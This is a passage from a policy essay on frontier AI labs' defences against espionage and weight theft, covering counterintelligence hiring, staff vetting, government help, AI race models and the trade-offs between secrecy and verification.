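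By June 2024, Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of employees, according to several people who worked at the companies. Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024), which cites them, links the change to American officials' growing alarm about Chinese spying. The venture capital firm Sequoia was urging some of the start-ups it had funded to do the same. The article also mentions worries that tighter screening would feed xenophobia, since many skilled workers in Silicon Valley have Asian ancestry.

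In the same month, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety and security committee. Aschenbrenner's essay also came out that June, so it is unlikely to have caused either decision. His memo to the board was a year older and could have had some influence.

Later, the labs hired counterintelligence specialists, whose job is to detect and stop spies. The best figures come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks the job market. Reuters compiled numbers from its data, and Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026, in Hindi) reports them. Anthropic hired 9 of these specialists in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip company Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence* reports the same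 figures, also from Revelio, so it isn't an independent check.

The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, which carries the Reuters article in English, adds that Revelio considers counterintelligence hiring a new phenomenon at frontier AI companies. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management company, said there weren't enough experienced people to meet demand. Open Philanthropy faced a similar shortage when it looked for a single security expert in 2018, though it had much less money to offer than the labs have now.

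Hires more than doubled in a year, but the companies were also growing quickly. Without staff totals for each year, the figures can't show whether Anthropic had more counterintelligence staff per employee in 2026 than in 2024. They also don't count security engineers in general, who handle most of the protection of weights.

In August 2025, Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt, David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Constantin reports that the company has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. In a recent job advertisement, Anthropic calls itself "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for states and advanced criminals.

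Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its personnel strictly. Coxon had called its background checks minimal or nonexistent. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring investors, and Coxon may not have known about every check. Anthropic may also have tightened its vetting after it hired him, in which case both accounts could be accurate.

Besides the applicants with false identities, Anthropic's stock-market filing lists pressure on existing employees from state-backed actors and competitors as a risk to the business. Eighteen months earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had excluded insiders compromised by a state from the security standard for its most dangerous models. The two documents don't contradict each other, because a company can disclose a risk without promising to eliminate it. But an investor who read only the filing might not realise that the standard had excluded these insiders.

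In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of its offices, and private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. These are the kind of improvements Aschenbrenner wanted when he complained in 2024 that outsiders could see in through the labs' office windows.

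According to Mint, OpenAI also trains its employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. In 2024, Andreessen said that bribing the cleaners would be enough to get into an American AI lab.

None of this kept the audio recorder out of an executive conference room in September 2026. Turnstiles don't stop someone with an employee's badge.

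Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Meta has released the weights of several models and is rated lower on safety than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet its physical precautions are at least as strict as anything reported about those two. A company can take such precautions purely to protect its commercial secrets.

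IANS reports that some technology companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised staff, among other things, to avoid strangers at industry events and not to drink alone in hotel bars. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer now at the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters that companies were becoming more aware of such approaches but "still have a long way to go".

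### Help from the government

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic asked the government to treat advanced AI somewhat like critical infrastructure, such as banking. Companies in those sectors share information about attacks with one another and with government agencies, and doing the same would help labs prepare for well-resourced hackers. Anthropic also suggested that the government could make good security a condition of its contracts with AI and cloud companies, and perhaps later a legal requirement. A lab can't impose security rules on its competitors, but a law could bind every lab, so that careful labs would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage.

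Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends that outside bodies, probably through national regulation, decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed a definition of "critical safety incident" that includes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights, as well as losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. The proposal treats weight theft as a safety failure, as Lahav argued it should be.

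Companies cannot search classified files for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service, which makes it harder for them to vet staff without the government's help. A US presidential memorandum dated 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, told agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their technology, including by helping them vet personnel. Because the partnerships are voluntary, a lab that prefers to hire quickly can decline. There is no public count of the companies that have accepted or the employees the government has helped to vet.

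The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. But the administration had disbanded the older strike force against technology theft. A White House official told The New York Times that the administration had taken counterintelligence and enforcement measures to protect American technology.

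### Did a safety mission help?

Promises to stop state attackers came late and remained incomplete. Anthropic said in 2023 that the technology was strategic and that well-resourced hackers would want it, but two years later its main security standard still didn't cover targeted state operations. Some delay was reasonable, because RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and a company shouldn't promise what it can't do. SL4 was a more realistic aim, but Anthropic still only recommends it for the industry and hasn't promised to meet it.

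Anthropic's conduct improved faster than its promises. It hired more counterintelligence staff than OpenAI in both 2025 and 2026, according to Revelio's figures, which suggests that it cared about espionage. But the largest increases came well after critics had made their case publicly, when the labs had much more money and more valuable secrets. Public pressure, commercial interest and concern about safety would all have encouraged the hiring.

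It is difficult to compare these labs fairly with those that lack a safety mission. Google had years of counter-espionage experience before the start-ups existed and still failed to notice Linwei Ding. Meta restricts access to its building as tightly as any of them. Anthropic stands out mainly because it published a precise list of the attackers it would and would not try to stop. Its shortcomings are therefore easier to find than those of a company that promised only "strong" security, but that openness should not count against it.

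Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, in policies, advertisements, filings and statements to journalists, or from people familiar with their plans. Revelio's numbers come from outside the companies, but they measure hiring rather than results. Anthropic commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes", and would be more useful if it tested the defences.

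## Whether tighter security makes AI development safer

Critics of the labs' record assume that better security would have made AI development safer. Their main reason is Aschenbrenner's argument that a lab with a protected lead has time to stop and check its newest model. But security slows a lab down, and secrecy can keep rivals from learning what they would need to know before agreeing to slow down themselves.

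### What a protected lead is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between security and speed. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and strict security slows them by 10% over the next 24 months. They lose 2.4 months of progress, so their lead shrinks to 9.6 months. Suppose also that a theft would erase the whole lead, and that the security measures stop theft completely. If the chance of theft without the measures is p, the average lead without them is 12 × (1 − p) months. Strict security therefore gives a longer lead on average only when p is above 20%.

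Real security measures would not stop every theft. If the chance of theft is 50% without them, the average lead is six months. With them, the average lead is 9.6 × (1 − q) months, where q is the remaining chance of theft, so they lengthen the lead only if q is below 37.5%. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 40% would slightly shorten the average lead, to about 5.8 months.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of the measures and the damage a theft would do. The last two columns below show how likely theft must be before perfect security would lengthen the average lead.

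| Slowdown over 24 months | Lead lost to the slowdown | If theft erases all 12 months | If theft erases 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 months | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 6 months | 50% | Never worthwhile |

Nobody can say which cell describes the real labs, because there is no good public estimate of the chance of theft or of the slowdown.

The average lead is also a crude measure of safety. If a lab needs six months to make a dangerous model safe, leads of 12 and 9.6 months are both long enough, so any reduction in the chance of theft helps. If it needs ten months, the slowdown makes the lead too short at 9.6 months, so even perfect security makes things worse.

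The example also leaves out China's own progress. Harris and Harris consider the Chinese labs real contenders even without espionage, so an American lead could disappear without any theft. American labs might also use up their lead over China trying to beat one another. The example treats the slowdown only as a drawback, although slower progress could give safety researchers time to catch up. Security also has a benefit that the example omits, because a stolen model can do harm once the thief removes its safeguards, whatever happens to the lead.

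### When rivals can see each other

Whether a lead makes a developer careful depends partly on what its competitors know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

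A team scores 1 if its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that is 1 or more. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up.

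Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give no chance of disaster when teams don't know any capabilities, even their own. The chance is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when capabilities are public. Halving the enmity lowers these last two figures to 19% and 23%. In their model, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage.

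The formula Δ/e supports tighter security, because a theft that narrows the gap makes the leader less careful. It also supports avoiding hostility. With a gap of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.4, the same drop that losing half the lead would cause. A security campaign that protected the lead but made the two countries much more hostile could therefore fail to make anyone safer.

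Emery-Xu, Park and Trager objected that the more capable team doesn't always win. They added luck to the model and found that rivals who know they are close will often still take care, because a small gain in speed isn't worth the risk of an accident. Public knowledge of the teams' capabilities was most dangerous only when a small advantage almost guaranteed victory. In less decisive races, revealing capabilities was safer than keeping them private. The journal version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describes how states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

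A theft could even reduce the danger under some assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a leader and a laggard who must each decide whether to use a technology before learning how to make it safe. A capable, hostile laggard that is slightly behind may use it early because that is its only chance of winning, and it has less reason to do so if it catches up. If the enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is far behind, catching up makes the race more dangerous. The models disagree because their assumptions differ, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too heavily on any of them, including their own.

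### Lessons from the atomic spies

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum combined the 2013 race model with the history of Soviet atomic espionage. Spying should narrow the leader's advantage, give rivals more information about each other and make them more hostile, each of which increases the danger in the model. The writer concluded that AI espionage would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, so people worried about AI have a reason to oppose it even if they don't care which lab wins.

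The Soviet Union received the American plutonium bomb design from two separate spies and tested a copy in August 1949. Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were spies. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks it may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, but that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. The discovery in 1946 that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for Moscow may also have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

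The same writer warned of risks from secrecy and strict staff vetting. Secrecy can keep outsiders from noticing that an AI system is behaving dangerously, and keep one developer's safety discoveries from reaching the others. It also tends to outlast its original purpose. If only careful labs vet their staff strictly, careless competitors can hire the people those labs reject.

In the discussion that followed, a sceptic pointed out that under complete secrecy the leader wouldn't know it was leading. It would prudently assume its rival was equally advanced and keep hurrying, so its lead wouldn't make it more cautious. The writer replied that a project can hide its techniques while its general level of capability is public. The sceptic then asked how anyone could make such disclosures honest and credible, which is a much harder problem than deciding what to disclose.

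### Does the security argument create the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to the way Aschenbrenner argues for security. It draws on securitisation theory, which studies how an issue becomes a matter of security. In this theory, somebody with authority declares a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable. The essay also draws on Nathan Sears, who examined ten possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that great powers tended to fail to address such threats when they put protecting their own nation ahead of protecting everybody.

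By the essay's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The essay argues that once a government believes it needs AI supremacy to survive, it will race even if it has no serious competitor, and will find it very hard to slow down later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument against supporters of racing, who treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper replies that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country can't treat its rival's choice as fixed.

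Sears's cases include some successes, such as the response to the ozone hole and the ban on biological weapons, so rivals can sometimes restrain themselves. But hostility between great powers may have caused both the nationalist language and the failures, in which case changing the language would achieve little. And the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but then ran a large secret programme, so shared concern for humanity did not ensure compliance.

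The objection is weak against many ordinary security measures. A lab can require two people to approve access to a model's weights because it fears terrorists or criminals, without mentioning China. *Against Aschenbrenner* itself accepts that labs could carry out their published safety policies, which include security, without any national-security framing. The objection is stronger against measures meant to stop a state's top-priority operation. RAND thought those measures would probably require help from national-security agencies. It is hard to ask for that help without describing a foreign enemy, and the agencies may want to direct the work in return.

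### Deterrence that needs a view inside

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to keep AI competition stable that depends on states being able to see into one another's projects. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no state would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and that the threatened state would sabotage the project first, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage every state from trying to dominate the others.

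Each state would need to know roughly how far its rivals had got, so the proposal involves surveillance of their projects and more transparency about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues still want model weights strongly protected, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

The Harris brothers were alarmed that a cheap strike could cripple an American data centre, but a deterrence theorist could argue that this vulnerability helps keep the peace. If the US set out to hide and guard a project so well that China could neither watch nor damage it, Beijing might attack out of fear before the defences were finished.

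The scheme's weakness is that progress is hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this problem is bigger than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show that the researchers inside have found a better training method. Deterrence fails if a rival misses a breakthrough, and a rival that wrongly believes there has been one may attack a harmless project. Relying on spies also risks theft, since an intruder who can read a lab's progress reports can often copy its methods. An agreed inspection could at least be limited to what the inspectors need to know.

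### If nobody can keep China out

Some people conclude that labs can't stop a determined state, so the only real protection is an agreement with it. One commenter on Ladish and Heim's 2022 post made this case, and expected a powerful state to get at least a lab's source code. The commenter also said espionage can sometimes help, because a government that learns its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners, and because spies can provide an imperfect check on whether others are keeping a treaty.

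The premise is uncertain. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 yet, which leaves open whether a great deal of money and several years of work would be enough. A reply to the commenter called this an untested hypothesis worth testing, because many plans for making AI safe would fail if developers could not protect the AI.

Partial security is useful even if the premise is true. China has a limited number of elite hackers and agents, so if a lab could defeat China's standard operations, China would have to use one of its few top-priority operations or give up on stealing the model. Delay also helps, because a thief who needs nine more months may get a model that the lab has already replaced. Security can also protect the model from criminal gangs, which an agreement with Beijing would not bind.

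Agreements also depend on security. A promise by America and China to limit a dangerous kind of model would achieve much less if somebody else could steal the models they already had. The difficulty of stopping China is a reason to add an agreement to the defences, but not to weaken them.

The earlier example somewhat supports Coxon's view that a lead China can steal is a poor reason to race. If theft has a 50% chance of erasing the lead, each month gained by hurrying adds only half a month to the average lead, while the lab still runs the full risk of hurrying.

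His argument is weaker as a case for slowing only the American labs. That would hold China back only to the extent that Chinese labs depend on American advances, and Harris and Harris think Chinese labs could compete without those advances. The risk of theft also gives the American labs as much reason to improve security as to slow down, and Coxon himself wants tighter security. According to NDTV, he favours mandatory background checks, security rules like those of a nationalised project, and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace and defence.

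### Vetting people or excluding a nationality

The most painful question in the dispute is whether labs should restrict hiring by nationality. By MacroPolo's count, 38% of the top AI specialists in the United States come from China. Some of them may now be American citizens, so a ban on Chinese nationals would affect a smaller group, but the labs would still lose a large share of their best researchers.

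The security gain from dismissing Chinese nationals depends on how strongly nationality predicts spying, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them Chinese nationals, and that one in 500 of the Chinese nationals and one in 5,000 of the others would pass secrets to Beijing. The chance that the lab has at least one informant would be about 59%. Dismissing all 380 would cut it to about 12%.

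But an intelligence service that lost its easiest recruits would try others. If it put more effort into bribing or blackmailing the remaining 620, and one in 1,000 agreed, the chance of having an informant would be back up to 46%. The lab would have dismissed 500 people for every informant it expected to remove, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong.

The example of the atomic spies suggests that such switching is realistic. Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee, and Ted Hall and David Greenglass were Americans. A rule against hiring Soviet citizens would have stopped none of them. Most of the Manhattan Project's spies acted out of ideology, and few foreigners now share Beijing's, so nationality might predict spying better today. But stealing from a private company carries lower penalties than stealing atomic secrets, which makes money a more plausible motive, and that motive doesn't depend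 on nationality.

Excluded researchers also take what they know with them. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, after unproven allegations that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China. An AI researcher who lost a job in San Francisco because of a Chinese passport could take years of unpublished methods to Beijing, and might well feel less loyal to their former employer. After the China Initiative's failed cases against academics, a ban would also confirm many Chinese scientists' fear that Americans will judge them by where they come from.

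Vetting individuals has far fewer drawbacks than a ban based on nationality. An employer can check debts, undisclosed jobs and foreign contacts, and apply the strictest checks to the few people who can reach the weights. Toner's "scalpel" is this kind of policy. Limits on access and reviews of large uploads apply to everyone, whatever their nationality. Unlike a ban, these measures guard against spies from any country. They can still be unfair if managers treat innocent family ties as a warning sign, so a lab needs clear rules and a way to appeal.

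### Secrecy against inspection

Most lab security measures don't interfere with engagement with China. Chinese and Western scientists can discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities without sharing its weights. Security and engagement start to conflict when an agreement depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

Two recent models by economists show why checking matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the best AI gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but self-interest alone can make them slow down when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm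 can hide its newest AI before releasing it, because the longer the delay, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms are racing, and neither can restart after it stops. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. But better monitoring isn't always safer. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, and it takes a larger improvement to make stopping attractive again. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but suggest that both of their models may also apply to America and China.

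Both models concern knowledge of a rival's progress rather than its methods. A lab could therefore keep its weights and training methods secret while letting outsiders verify what its AI systems can do or how much computing power it is using. Toner similarly distinguished what labs should disclose from what they should protect.

The distinction is less clear in practice. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project, which left out the most sensitive technical details. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and a guide to which methods might work. Inspectors who learned the size and timing of an AI training run, or saw how a data centre connected its chips, could take home similar hints. Cryptographic proofs of the kind Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested might let a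 lab reveal less, if someone can make them work for a whole data centre.

The conflict would be sharpest at SL5. An SL5 building is meant to keep out people like foreign inspectors, so its designers would have to plan for inspection from the start. The conflict is much smaller at lower levels. Keeping weights off laptops, checking contractors' access and investigating an employee's uploads would make a lab harder to steal from without making an agreement with China harder to verify.
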